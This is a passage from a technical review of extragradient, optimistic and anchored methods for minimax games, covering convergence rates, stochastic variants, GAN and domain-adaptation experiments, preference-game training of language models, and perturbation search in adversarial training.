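where $u'$ and $v'$ stay within a distance $D$ of the solution so that the gap is finite. The gap is the total that the two players could gain if each changed its own choice alone. In the game $uv$ it equals $D(|u| + |v|)$. The gap of the average falls at a rate of $1/T$, and no method that uses only gradients has a better worst-case rate.

The last point converges more slowly than the average of the points. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) proved in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* that the last point's gap falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ and that this rate cannot be improved. Their lower bound also covers methods with several trial steps per update, and shrinking extragradient's step size over time does not improve the rate either.

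Weak interaction between the players separates the two rates. Suppose a game contains one copy of $uv$, which keeps the step size below 1, and a second copy scaled down to $0.02uv$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the second copy has an effective step size of 0.01. Starting from $(1, 0)$, its points circle the origin about 16 times in 10,000 steps, but the last point is still 0.61 from the origin. The average of the points is only 0.006 away because points on opposite sides of the origin cancel.

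However, the worst game is different for each $T$. In any fixed bilinear game with a unique solution, the last point's distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per step. The last point eventually gets closer than the average, which still includes the early points. After 100 steps on $uv$ with $\eta = 0.5$, the last point is about 0.00003 from the origin and the average is about 0.018 away.

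The guarantee for the average also relies on the game being convex-concave, so it does not apply to averaged neural network weights. Golowich and colleagues note that in GAN training the last point usually performs reasonably well, although averaging works better in some experiments.

Their proof of the upper bound also assumed that the derivative of $F$ is Lipschitz, and they suspected that this was necessary. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021) removed this assumption in *Extragradient Method*. They proved that for any monotone, Lipschitz $F$ and any $\eta \le 1/(\sqrt2L)$, the last point satisfies almost exactly the bound above for the best point, with $T + 1$ in place of $T$. The key step is showing that $\|F\|$ never rises from one point to the next. They found the proof by having a computer search for the worst possible $F$. The solution showed which three inequalities to combine, and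 with what weights. In the same kind of search, $\|F\|$ could rise when the update was shorter than the trial step.

If the players are constrained, $\|F\|$ is the wrong measure because it need not be zero at a solution. For example, a maximiser at the edge of its perturbation budget may still have a large gradient pointing outward. In *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) instead measure only the part of the movement that the constraints do not block, and prove the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate for every convex constraint set. Their original proof used a polynomial identity in 27 variables, also found by computer.

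### A faster rate from anchoring

Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, improve the rate by pulling every step slightly back toward the starting point $z_0$:

$$p_k = z_k + \frac{z_0 - z_k}{k+2}, \qquad \tilde z_k = p_k - \eta F(z_k), \qquad z_{k+1} = p_k - \eta F(\tilde z_k).$$

The pull, or anchor, weakens as $k$ grows. With $\eta = 1/(8L)$, they prove that $\|F(z_k)\|^2 \le 260L^2D^2/(k+1)^2$, and a varying step size cuts the constant to about 27. The proof tracks the quantity

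$$A_k\|F(z_k)\|^2 + B_k\langle F(z_k),\, z_k - z_0\rangle,$$

where $A_k$ grows like $k^2$ and $B_k$ like $k$. In the version with varying steps this quantity never increases, which forces $\|F(z_k)\|^2$ to fall like $1/k^2$. Yoon and Ryu also show that no deterministic method based on gradients can improve on this order. The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues does not apply, because it covers methods that repeat the same update at every step, and the weight of the anchor changes.

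| Method and point | Measure of error | Worst-case rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, average of look-ahead points | Gap | $1/T$ |
| Extragradient, last point | Gap | $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Extragradient, last point | $\lVert F\rVert^2$ | $1/T$ |
| Anchored extragradient, last point | $\lVert F\rVert^2$ | $1/T^2$ |

Lee and Kim, in *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, reduce the constant further, to 4. If $L = D = 1$, their bound guarantees $\|F\| \le 0.01$ within 200 steps, compared with about 40,000 under the bound for ordinary extragradient.

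But a method with a better worst-case guarantee can be slower on an easy game. On $uv$, the method of Lee and Kim is 0.04 from the origin after 50 steps, whereas ordinary extragradient at its best step size is within 0.001.

### Beyond convex-concave games

The proof that the distance falls used monotonicity only once, to compare the look-ahead point with the solution. It is therefore enough to have one solution $z^*$ such that, for every $z$,

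$$\langle F(z),\, z - z^*\rangle \ge 0.$$

The Minty condition means that the direction $-F(z)$ never points away from $z^*$. *Optimistic Dual Extrapolation for Coherent Non-monotone Variational Inequalities* gives the example $f = u^2v^2$, which is not concave in $v$. With $z^* = (0,0)$, the inner product of $F(z)$ and $z - z^*$ is $2u^2v^2 - 2u^2v^2 = 0$, so the condition holds.

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, relax the requirement further. Their weak Minty condition allows $-F(z)$ to point away from $z^*$, but only by an amount tied to the size of $F$:

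$$\langle F(z),\, z - z^*\rangle \ge -\rho\|F(z)\|^2, \qquad \rho \ge 0.$$

(Papers differ in the sign and scale of $\rho$.) Their algorithm, EG+, is extragradient with an update shorter than the trial step:

$$\tilde z = z - \gamma F(z), \qquad z^+ = z - \alpha\gamma F(\tilde z), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Repeating the earlier expansion shows why this helps. For $\gamma \le 1/L$,

$$\|z^+ - z^*\|^2 \le \|z - z^*\|^2 - \alpha\gamma^2\Big(1 - \frac{2\rho}{\gamma} - \alpha\Big)\|F(\tilde z)\|^2.$$

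The distance falls if $\alpha < 1 - 2\rho/\gamma$. A longer trial step (larger $\gamma$) makes the term $2\rho/\gamma$ smaller, and a shorter update (smaller $\alpha$) makes the condition easier to satisfy. Diakonikolas and colleagues used $\gamma = 1/L$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, and proved that for $\rho < 1/(8L)$ the smallest $\|F\|$ found falls like $1/\sqrt k$.

*Escaping limit cycles* (Pethick, Latafat and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to every $\rho < 1/(2L)$ and to problems with constraints. It also shows that the upper bound on $\alpha$ is exact when $\gamma = 1/L$. For any $\alpha$ at or above that bound, EG+ fails to converge for some $F$ that satisfies the weak Minty condition. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the limit is $\rho = 1/(4L)$.

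A test problem from Lee and Kim makes the difference visible:

$$f(u,v) = -\tfrac16u^2 + \tfrac{2\sqrt2}{3}uv + \tfrac16v^2.$$

Here $L = 1$ and $\rho = 1/3$. Ordinary extragradient diverges at every step size. EG+ with $\gamma = 1$ multiplies the squared distance to the origin by $1 - \tfrac89\alpha + \tfrac83\alpha^2$ per step. This factor is 1.22 for $\alpha = 1/2$ and 0.93 for $\alpha = 1/6$. It is below 1 when $0 < \alpha < 1/3$, so EG+ converges in that range, which matches the theory.

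Outside convex-concave games, a guarantee of convergence to a stationary point (a zero of $F$) may be of little use. In the example above, the origin is the only zero of $F$, but it is not a saddle point. With $v = 0$ the function is $-u^2/6$, so the minimiser would do better by moving away from the origin in either direction.

The fast extragradient method of Lee and Kim combines the anchor with unequal steps:

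$$\begin{aligned}
p_k &= z_k + \frac{z_0 - z_k}{k+1}, \\
\tilde z_k &= p_k - \frac{k}{k+1}\Big(\frac1L - 2\rho\Big)F(z_k), \\
z_{k+1} &= p_k - \frac1LF(\tilde z_k) + \frac{k}{k+1}\,2\rho F(z_k).
\end{aligned}$$

The update uses the gradient at the current point a second time, which they found essential. They prove that

$$\|F(z_k)\|^2 \le \frac{4D^2}{(1/L - 2\rho)^2k^2}$$

for $\rho < 1/(2L)$. In return, they need a stronger condition called negative comonotonicity, $\langle F(z) - F(z'), z - z'\rangle \ge -\rho\|F(z) - F(z')\|^2$ for every pair of points. The weak Minty condition compares each point only with $z^*$. Negative comonotonicity can hold when the interaction between the players is strong enough to outweigh curvature of the wrong sign, as in the test problem. There the fast extragradient method converged, while the anchored methods of Yoon and Ryu and EG+ with $\alpha = 1/2$ diverged.

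### Limit cycles and hardness

On $uv$, the exact curve $dz/dt = -F(z)$ is a circle, so even a slight inward pull leads to the solution. Other games have an attracting limit cycle, a closed loop that draws in nearby paths. One is

$$f(u,v) = uv - 0.05(u^2 - v^2) + 0.025(u^4 - v^4).$$

Along the exact curve, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $0.2(u^2 + v^2 - u^4 - v^4)$. This rate is positive within a distance of 1 (except at the origin) and negative beyond $\sqrt2$, so paths end up circling between those distances. Extragradient with $\eta = 0.1$ also ends up on a loop, roughly 0.8 from the origin. With $\eta = 0.5$, it pulls inward strongly enough to get from $(1,0)$ to the origin, the only point where $F$ is zero.

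Small steps are not always safe. According to Pethick and colleagues, Hsieh and colleagues proved in 2021 that a large family of methods, including extragradient with a shrinking step size, can converge to attracting limit cycles. As the step shrinks, the inward pull fades faster than the movement around the cycle.

In Forsaken, one of Hsieh's examples, EG+ also ends on the cycle. CurvatureEG+, a method by Pethick and colleagues, reaches the stationary point instead by lengthening the trial step wherever the local curvature permits. It starts from a trial step slightly below $1/\|J\|$, where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at the current point, and shortens it if necessary.

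No such adjustment can work efficiently on every smooth game. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis studied problems with constraints, where an approximate local solution always exists. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues' summary of the result, finding one is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm. An algorithm that can only query values and gradients may need exponentially many queries. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent efficiently finds an approximate stationary point of a smooth function. The hardness results describe the worst case, so a particular game may still be easy.

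The problem is much easier if only the minimiser's side is non-convex. Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, combine extragradient steps with momentum and a slowly moving centre for the minimiser. If the function is concave for the maximiser, the method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ gradient evaluations to bring both players' first-order errors below $\varepsilon$. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ evaluations to find a nearly stationary point of the worst-case loss $\max_v f(u,v)$, which is closer to the aim of adversarial training. They also prove matching lower bounds for a broad class of gradient methods.

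### Weaker smoothness and RAMPAGE

Some well-behaved problems have no single Lipschitz constant. For $f(u) = u^4/4$, the gradient is $u^3$ and its slope $3u^2$ grows without limit. Recent work instead allows the constant to grow with $F$:

$$\|F(z) - F(z')\| \le \big(L_0 + L_1\max\|F\|^a\big)\|z - z'\|, \qquad 0 < a \le 1,$$

where the maximum is over the line between $z$ and $z'$. The example satisfies this with $L_0 = 0$, $L_1 = 3$ and $a = 2/3$. Choudhury and Loizou analysed extragradient under this kind of condition in 2025. In *RAMPAGE* (2026), Luo and colleagues use it to analyse their randomised alternative to extragradient, with a step size that shrinks where $\|F\|$ is large. Their proof still requires $F$ to be monotone.

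Luo and colleagues treat extragradient as a biased integration rule for the average of $F$ along a segment twice as long as the trial step,

$$I = \int_0^1 F\big(z - 2\eta sF(z)\big)\,ds.$$

The look-ahead point is the midpoint of this segment, and using its value alone gives the error

$$I - F(\tilde z) = \frac{\eta^2}{6}\nabla^2F(z)[F(z), F(z)] + O(\eta^3),$$

where $\nabla^2F(z)[F(z),F(z)]$ is the second derivative of $F$ in the direction $F(z)$, scaled by $\|F(z)\|^2$. For the one-dimensional field $F(z) = z^2$ at $z = 1$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the midpoint value is 0.81 and the average is 0.8133.

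RAMPAGE uses a random point on the segment instead. The symmetric pair described earlier belongs to RAMPAGE+, which draws $s$ uniformly between 0 and 1:

$$y = z - 2\eta sF(z), \qquad y' = z - 2\eta(1-s)F(z), \qquad z^+ = z - \frac{\eta}{2}\big(F(y) + F(y')\big).$$

In the example, the pair gives a value between 0.81 and 0.82, depending on $s$, and 0.8133 on average. Removing the bias reduces the total error only modestly, because each draw adds some randomness. To leading order, the expected squared error of RAMPAGE+ is 80% of extragradient's.

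"Bias" here means distance from a target that Luo and colleagues chose. The segment is straight and does not follow the curve $dz/dt = -F(z)$.

In smooth convex-concave games, the gap of the averaged trial points falls at a rate of $1/k$ under RAMPAGE+, the same order as for extragradient. The guarantee holds for steps up to about $0.37/L$, compared with $1/L$ for extragradient, although RAMPAGE+ tolerated longer steps in experiments that included a small adversarial training problem.

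### Deep networks under attack

Adversarial training clearly meets one of the conditions above, because the usual perturbation budgets are convex sets. Monotonicity fails for networks because their loss is non-convex in the weights. It also fails for logistic regression, where the loss is convex in the weights, because the loss is also convex in the perturbation and monotonicity requires it to be concave there. The method of Zhang, Xu and So therefore has no convergence guarantee even for logistic regression. The Lipschitz condition fails for networks with the common ReLU activation, $\max(0, x)$, because their gradients jump where a unit switches on or off.

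The weak Minty condition and negative comonotonicity are harder to rule out, but Diakonikolas and colleagues, Pethick and colleagues, and Lee and Kim do not show that either holds for a deep network under attack. Apart from general function classes and small constructed games, their main application is a two-player game from reinforcement learning, which satisfies the weak Minty condition. Checking this condition for a network would mean testing $F$ at every combination of weights and perturbations against a solution that nobody knows in advance.

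These theorems also do not cover the signed steps and fresh perturbations of standard adversarial training. The rates above assume exact gradients, but this training computes its weight gradients from random batches.

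## Stochastic and single-gradient versions, and how they fare in training

Extragradient has two problems when used to train neural networks. Each update needs two gradients, and computing gradients is most of the work of training, so comparing methods by number of updates makes extragradient look more efficient than it is. The gradients also come from random minibatches, so the trial step partly follows noise. Both problems have fixes, but the fix for the first that needs the least computation makes the second harder to solve.

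### Reusing the previous gradient

The optimistic gradient method takes its trial step with a gradient it already has, the one from the previous look-ahead point:

$$\tilde z_k = z_k - \eta F(\tilde z_{k-1}), \qquad z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta F(\tilde z_k).$$

Only $F(\tilde z_k)$ is new, so each update costs one gradient, plus the memory to store it. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, credit the idea to Popov (1980). Gidel and colleagues arrived at it independently and called it extrapolation from the past. Without constraints, the two lines combine into one:

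$$\tilde z_{k+1} = \tilde z_k - \eta F(\tilde z_k) - \eta\big(F(\tilde z_k) - F(\tilde z_{k-1})\big).$$

This is a GDA step plus a correction, which assumes that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did.

An old gradient is good enough because the previous look-ahead point was an estimate of the players' current position. For small steps, the error in this estimate is of order $\eta^2$ and changes the next update only by order $\eta^4$.

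On the game $uv$, starting from $(1,0)$ with $\eta = 0.5$, the optimistic method has no stored gradient for its first update, so it matches extragradient and reaches $(0.75, 0.5)$. The second update uses the stored gradient $(0.5, -1)$ to get the look-ahead point $(0.5, 1)$, then steps from $(0.75, 0.5)$ with the gradient computed there, reaching $(0.25, 0.75)$. After ten updates, the optimistic method has used 11 gradients and its squared distance to the origin is 0.018, while extragradient has used 20 and its squared distance is 0.125. However, the optimistic method diverges on this game once the step exceeds about 0.58, whereas extragradient diverges only above 1.

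The shorter step limit also appears in the general theory. For monotone games with noisy gradients, Gidel and colleagues bound the expected error of the averaged look-ahead points after $T$ updates by

$$\frac{R^2}{\eta T} + \frac72\eta\sigma^2 \;\;\text{(extragradient)}, \qquad \frac{R^2}{\eta T} + \frac{13}2\eta\sigma^2 \;\;\text{(optimistic)},$$

where $R$ is the largest distance between two allowed points and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradients. The first bound holds for steps up to $1/(\sqrt3L)$ and the second only for steps half as long. If both methods use their longest allowed step and the same number of gradients, the first terms are equal. In the worst case, then, the saving is guaranteed only if the step size was going to be small anyway.

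The optimistic idea also works beyond monotone games. Song and colleagues built a one-gradient method for all games that meet the Minty condition. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates to reach error $\varepsilon$, as does the best two-gradient method they knew of. With noisy gradients, both methods need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$.

### Minibatch noise

An extragradient update can compute its two gradients on the same minibatch or on two different ones, and this choice can determine whether the method converges.

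Suppose that half of all minibatches give the game $3uv$ and the other half give $-uv$. The average game is $uv$, and the origin solves all three. Write $\xi$ for the multiplier (3 or $-1$) in the trial step and $\xi'$ for the multiplier in the update. An extragradient update then multiplies the squared distance to the origin by

$$(1 - \eta^2\xi\xi')^2 + \eta^2\xi'^2.$$

If the update uses a fresh minibatch, the average of this factor is $1 + 3\eta^2 + 25\eta^4$, which is above 1 for every step size. If the update reuses the minibatch from the extrapolation step, the average is $1 - 5\eta^2 + 41\eta^4$, which is below 1 for step sizes up to about 0.35.

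The difference comes from the inward pull, $\eta^2\xi\xi'$. If both gradients use the same minibatch, the pull is $\eta^2\xi^2$, which is never negative. In a $-uv$ minibatch, both steps go the wrong way round, but the two sign errors cancel in the product. With different minibatches, $\xi$ and $\xi'$ can have opposite signs, which makes the product negative and pushes the iterates outward.

Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient*, argue for using the same minibatch for both gradients in each iteration. The earlier stochastic version, which they attribute to Juditsky and colleagues (2011), drew a separate minibatch for each. Extragradient works because it approximates the proximal point step. With a single minibatch, it approximates that step for the minibatch's game, but with two it doesn't seem to approximate such a step for any game. In tests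 on random bilinear games, the same-sample version was the only one that did not diverge when the gradient noise persisted at the solution.

Gidel and colleagues also had a sound reason to prefer fresh minibatches. The look-ahead point depends on the first minibatch, so a gradient computed there on the same minibatch is a biased estimate of $F$, which weakens their guarantee for the same-sample version. In the example above, the bias happens to help because it makes the average pull five times as strong. Mishchenko and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their guarantees by assuming that every minibatch's game is monotone, not just the average game.

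The optimistic method cannot reuse the minibatch in this way, because its stored gradient comes from the previous minibatch. It diverges in the example too. Mishchenko and colleagues report that Chavdarova and colleagues (2019) had already shown that both the optimistic and the fresh-sample methods diverge on noisy bilinear games.

Another fix is to make the trial step longer than the update, which Acuna and colleagues attribute to Hsieh and colleagues (2020). The inward pull is proportional to the product of the two step sizes, while the growth caused by noise is proportional to the square of the update step alone. Shrinking only the update therefore reduces this growth faster than it reduces the pull. In the example, the method converges even with fresh minibatches when the trial step is 0.5 and the update step is 0.05. Mishchenko and colleagues find the same asymmetry in bilinear games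 without noise, where a very long trial step is safe if the update is short, but a very long update is not safe even if the trial step is short.

The table applies each method to the example, with steps of 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Gradients per update | Minibatches per update | Change in expected squared distance per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 | 1 | +5.0% |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | 1 | +3.7% |
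| Extragradient, fresh minibatch | 2 | 2 | +3.3% |
| Extragradient, fresh minibatch, steps 0.5 and 0.05 | 2 | 2 | −2.2% |
| Extragradient, same minibatch | 2 | 1 | −4.6% |

Chavdarova and colleagues took a different approach, which was to reduce the noise itself. Variance reduction stores a snapshot $s$ of the weights along with the exact gradient $F(s)$ over the whole training set, and then estimates the gradient at $z$ as

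$$F(s) + F_\xi(z) - F_\xi(s),$$

where $F_\xi$ is the gradient on a minibatch. Near the snapshot, most of the noise cancels. According to Mishchenko and colleagues, the resulting extragradient method needs on the order of $(n + L/\mu)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps for $n$ training examples, but only in strongly convex-concave games, where $\mu$ measures the strength of the curvature. The price is high. Each estimate takes two minibatch gradients, so an extragradient update takes four, on top of regular passes through the whole data set. Feoktistov and colleagues add that variance reduction usually fails in deep learning, because random data augmentation and batch normalisation mean that the loss is no longer a fixed sum over examples.

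### Extragradient with Adam

Most of these analyses assume plain gradient steps, but people who train GANs usually use Adam. Adam keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second, separately for each weight. ExtraAdam, which Gidel and colleagues proposed, adds a trial step:

1. Compute a gradient at the current weights, or reuse the one from the last look-ahead point.
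2. Update both running averages and take an Adam step to the look-ahead point.
3. Compute a gradient there on a new minibatch and update both averages again.
4. Take an Adam step from the original weights, using the new averages.

ExtraAdam changes how the steps are scaled but does not address the noise. It is only loosely an extragradient method because its running averages change between the two steps, so the steps follow different vector fields. Gidel and colleagues did not prove that it converges. The averaging also dilutes the look-ahead gradient. With Gidel and colleagues' setting of 0.5 for the first running average, half of the update's direction comes from older gradients. Mishchenko and colleagues found that the extra step mattered only if this average was switched off.

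Nearly all deep-learning work with optimistic methods swaps in Adam-style steps in this way, according to Feoktistov and colleagues, who object that the theory does not carry over automatically. Their own optimiser, ALSO, comes with a proof for smooth non-convex losses. It trains a model against an opponent who shifts weight among groups of training data, such as classes, toward those with the highest loss. Up to scaling, the problem is

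$$\min_\theta \max_\pi \; \sum_i \pi_i f_i(\theta) + \frac{\tau}{2}\|\theta\|^2 - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on group $i$ and $\pi_i$ its weight. The KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps $\pi$ close to a chosen starting distribution $\hat\pi$.

ALSO replaces the current minibatch gradient $g_k$ with $(1+\alpha)g_k - \alpha g_{k-1}$ and passes the result to Adam. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the optimistic correction. The opponent's gradient consists of the group losses, which training already computes, so the look-ahead adds almost no computation. Feoktistov and colleagues report better results than ordinary training and earlier methods of this kind on several tasks, including training on unbalanced data and against adversarial attacks.

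### Generative adversarial networks

The first large tests of look-ahead steps in deep learning date from 2018 to 2020, when GANs were the leading way to generate images. Gidel and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 for 500,000 generator updates, using five random seeds and tuning each method's settings separately. Their main measure was the inception score, which is high when a separate classifier assigns varied labels to the generated images and is confident in each one.

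The experiments used two architectures, a small DCGAN and a larger ResNet. They constrained the discriminator (the network that classifies images as real or generated) either by clipping its weights or by penalising large gradients. SimAdam updates both networks at once, while AltAdam5 updates the discriminator five times for each generator update. PastExtraAdam is ExtraAdam with the reused gradient, and Optimistic Adam is a similar, earlier method. The table gives the best score each method reached without averaging the weights. The gradient count includes both networks.

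| Method | Gradients per generator update | DCGAN, clipping | DCGAN, penalty | ResNet, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimAdam | 2 | 6.05 | 6.00 | 7.51 |
| AltAdam5 | 6 | 5.45 | 6.25 | 7.57 |
| ExtraAdam | 4 | 6.38 | 6.22 | 7.90 |
| PastExtraAdam | 2 | 5.98 | 6.27 | 7.84 |
| Optimistic Adam | 2 | 5.74 | not given | 7.98 |

ExtraAdam beat SimAdam in all three settings, but it computed twice as many gradients. The two methods that look ahead by reusing a gradient are a fairer comparison, because they compute as many gradients as SimAdam. They beat SimAdam by 0.27 to 0.47 points in the two settings with a gradient penalty, but did worse in the one with clipping.

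The best-known figure from this work is an improvement of 4–6%. It compares ExtraAdam, with the weights averaged over training, to a model that Miyato and colleagues published in 2018, not to the same GAN trained with plain Adam. The scores don't quite match the figure. ExtraAdam with averaging scored 8.47 against Miyato's 8.2, a gain of about 3%. Its Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, was 16.78 against 21.7, a much larger gain. Averaging contributed a good deal to both results, since ExtraAdam alone scored 7.90 and 19.42.

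Gidel and colleagues also found ExtraAdam less sensitive to the learning rate than AltAdam5. A less sensitive method needs fewer trial runs, an advantage that a table of best scores doesn't show.

Mishchenko and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained a GAN on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Counting each ExtraAdam iteration as two, they found it slower than Adam at all three combinations of learning rates they tried. This comparison is not decisive either, because it used only three seeds and tracked the losses of the two networks, which they call an ambiguous way to compare methods. They also kept the coefficient for the running average of gradients at 0.5, although they had found that this average weakens the effect of the extra step.

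The two results are compatible, because a method can make slower progress per gradient and still eventually produce better pictures. Gidel and colleagues compared the best pictures from a long run, while Mishchenko and colleagues compared progress per gradient.

Mishchenko and colleagues also trained an ordinary image classifier, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with plain extragradient and plain SGD. Extragradient was slower and reached a lower final accuracy. The theory suggests this result for a problem with only one player, where they proved that extragradient's convergence rate only matches SGD's.

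### Domain adaptation

In Acuna and colleagues' domain-adversarial experiments on handwritten digits, extragradient came last and Heun's method, which averages the two gradients, came out ahead. The experiments use three networks: a feature extractor that turns images into internal features, a classifier that labels the images, and a domain classifier that predicts which of two data sets each image came from. The game is partly cooperative because the feature extractor is trained to help the classifier and hinder the domain classifier.

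This mixture may explain the poor result. Keeping only the first correction in the step size, the methods follow the curves

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{GDA:} \quad & \frac{dz}{dt} = -F - \frac\eta2 JF \\
\text{Extragradient:} \quad & \frac{dz}{dt} = -F + \frac\eta2 JF \\
\text{Heun:} \quad & \frac{dz}{dt} = -F
\end{aligned}$$

where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$. The extra term in extragradient damps rotation, but it also works against progress in directions where the players cooperate, and with a large enough step it reverses that progress. Heun's method has no such term.

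The other methods in the digit comparison were Adam, gradient descent with and without Nesterov's momentum, and consensus optimisation, which adds a penalty on the size of $F$ and slightly outperformed gradient descent. Acuna and colleagues gave the game-specific methods equal tuning budgets.

Acuna and colleagues then tested Heun's method on VisDA-2017, where a network learns from computer-generated pictures of objects and has to classify real ones. Accuracy rose from 71.7% with gradient descent with momentum to 73.8% with Heun's method. With a stronger training framework, it rose from 72.9% to 76.4%, and training took 10,500 iterations instead of 29,500. That is 64% fewer iterations but only 29% fewer gradients, because Heun's method computes two gradients per iteration. The runs with Heun's method also used a higher learning rate and, in the first comparison, a different batch size (128),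 so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the integration rule. Acuna and colleagues would reply that the method's purpose is to tolerate a higher learning rate.

These gains are evidence against extragradient, at least for this kind of game. They can easily be misread as evidence for it because both methods compute a gradient at a look-ahead point.

### Preference games for language models

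More recently, researchers have used extragradient methods to train language models on human preferences. The usual approach gives every response a numerical reward, which implies that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Preferences pooled over many people can violate this. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) therefore treats training as a game between two models, in which each is trained to produce the response that people prefer.

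Let $P_{y,y'}$ be the probability that people prefer response $y$ to $y'$, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the two models' probabilities over responses to a given prompt. The game is

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} \; \pi_1^\top P\pi_2 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the first model's win rate. The other two keep both models close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The players are symmetric, so one model can play both sides. If $\theta$ holds a separate logit for each response, the update is

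$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde\theta_k &= \theta_k - \eta\beta(\theta_k - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \eta P\pi_k, \\
\theta_{k+1} &= \theta_k - \eta\beta(\theta_k - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \eta P\tilde\pi_k.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $P\pi_k$ lists each response's win rate against the current model, and $P\tilde\pi_k$ lists its win rate against the look-ahead model. The pull toward the reference uses the original logits in both steps, so the look-ahead changes only the opponent. Without that pull, the update is mirror-prox with multiplicative steps.

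If there are three responses, where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the equilibrium gives each a probability of 1/3. In this example, the model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for A, B and C, with $\eta = 1$ and no reference penalty. A plain step moves the model to about 0.498, 0.220 and 0.282, and the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the model rises from 0.057 to 0.061. The extragradient update moves the model to about 0.486, 0.225 and 0.288 instead, and the divergence falls to 0.053.

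Zhou and colleagues prove that with exact win rates each update multiplies the divergence by at most $1 - \eta\beta$, and that noise adds only a constant floor. But the guarantee only covers step sizes $\eta$ up to $1/(\beta + 2N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. This limit is usable for a table of ten responses, but far too small for a language model, which can produce a vast number of them. The theorem also assumes a separate logit for each response, which a network does not have.

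For a network, Zhou and colleagues turn each step into a gradient step on a squared loss. They sample two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, plus an opponent's response $y''$. Let $h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which is positive when the model is more likely than the reference to give the response $y$. The loss is

$$\left(h(y) - h(y') - \frac{P_{y,y''} - P_{y',y''}}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

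The trial step takes $y''$ from the current model, while the update takes it from the look-ahead model but still uses the gradient at the original weights.

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on Gemma 2, an open model with about two billion parameters. One copy, fine-tuned on general instructions, was the reference and the starting point. Another, fine-tuned on preference data, replaced human judges. They trained with each method for ten epochs on prompts from a safety data set and kept the two checkpoints that won most often against the reference. The ranges below cover all pairings of these checkpoints.

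| Opponent | EGPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 76.9–77.4% |
| Online IPO 1 (EGPO without the look-ahead) | 56.4–57.9% |
| Online IPO 2 (samples all responses from the current model) | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD (opponent is a blend of the current and reference models) | 53.3–56.0% |
| Nash-MD-PG (Nash-MD with policy gradients) | 73.6–74.2% |
| Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) | 50.6–53.1% |

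The most informative comparison is between EGPO and Online IPO 1, because Online IPO 1 is the same method without the look-ahead. Online IPO 1 beat the reference 71.8–72.8% of the time, about five percentage points less than EGPO. EGPO's lead over MPO is small.

The judge's preferences were indeed inconsistent. MPO won less often than Nash-MD against the reference, yet it beat Nash-MD head to head.

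EGPO probably keeps its advantage over Online IPO 1 when the two are compared at equal numbers of gradients. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EGPO uses two consecutive iterations for each update of the model. If each iteration takes its own minibatch, both methods compute the same number of gradients per epoch. If EGPO instead computes two gradients per minibatch, its checkpoint from epoch 5 has used as many gradients as ten epochs of Online IPO 1. That checkpoint beat the reference 76.9% of the time, while Online IPO 1 never exceeded 72.8% in ten epochs.

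In simulations with ten responses and exact win rates, the look-ahead helped most when $\beta$ was small. With a larger $\beta$, Online IPO 1 did about as well. The stronger pull toward the reference acts as friction, which makes the look-ahead less necessary.

The same judge supplied the training signal, selected the checkpoints and scored the matches. The win rates therefore show that EGPO is better at producing outputs this judge prefers, and human readers might see a smaller difference.

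## Look-ahead steps in the search for a perturbation

Adversarial training holds the weights fixed while it searches for a perturbation, so the search is only a maximisation problem. Korpelevich found that extragradient has no advantage in smooth convex minimisation, and the same holds for maximising a smooth concave function. But a network's loss is not concave everywhere, so her finding does not establish whether extragradient helps in this search.

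### An extragradient version of PGD

Let $x_s$ be the perturbed image after $s$ steps, and let $P$ be the projection onto the allowed range around the clean image. Leaving out PGD's sign function for now, an extragradient step is

$$\tilde x_s = P\big(x_s + \alpha \nabla_x L(x_s)\big), \qquad x_{s+1} = P\big(x_s + \alpha \nabla_x L(\tilde x_s)\big).$$

The clean image matters only through the projection.

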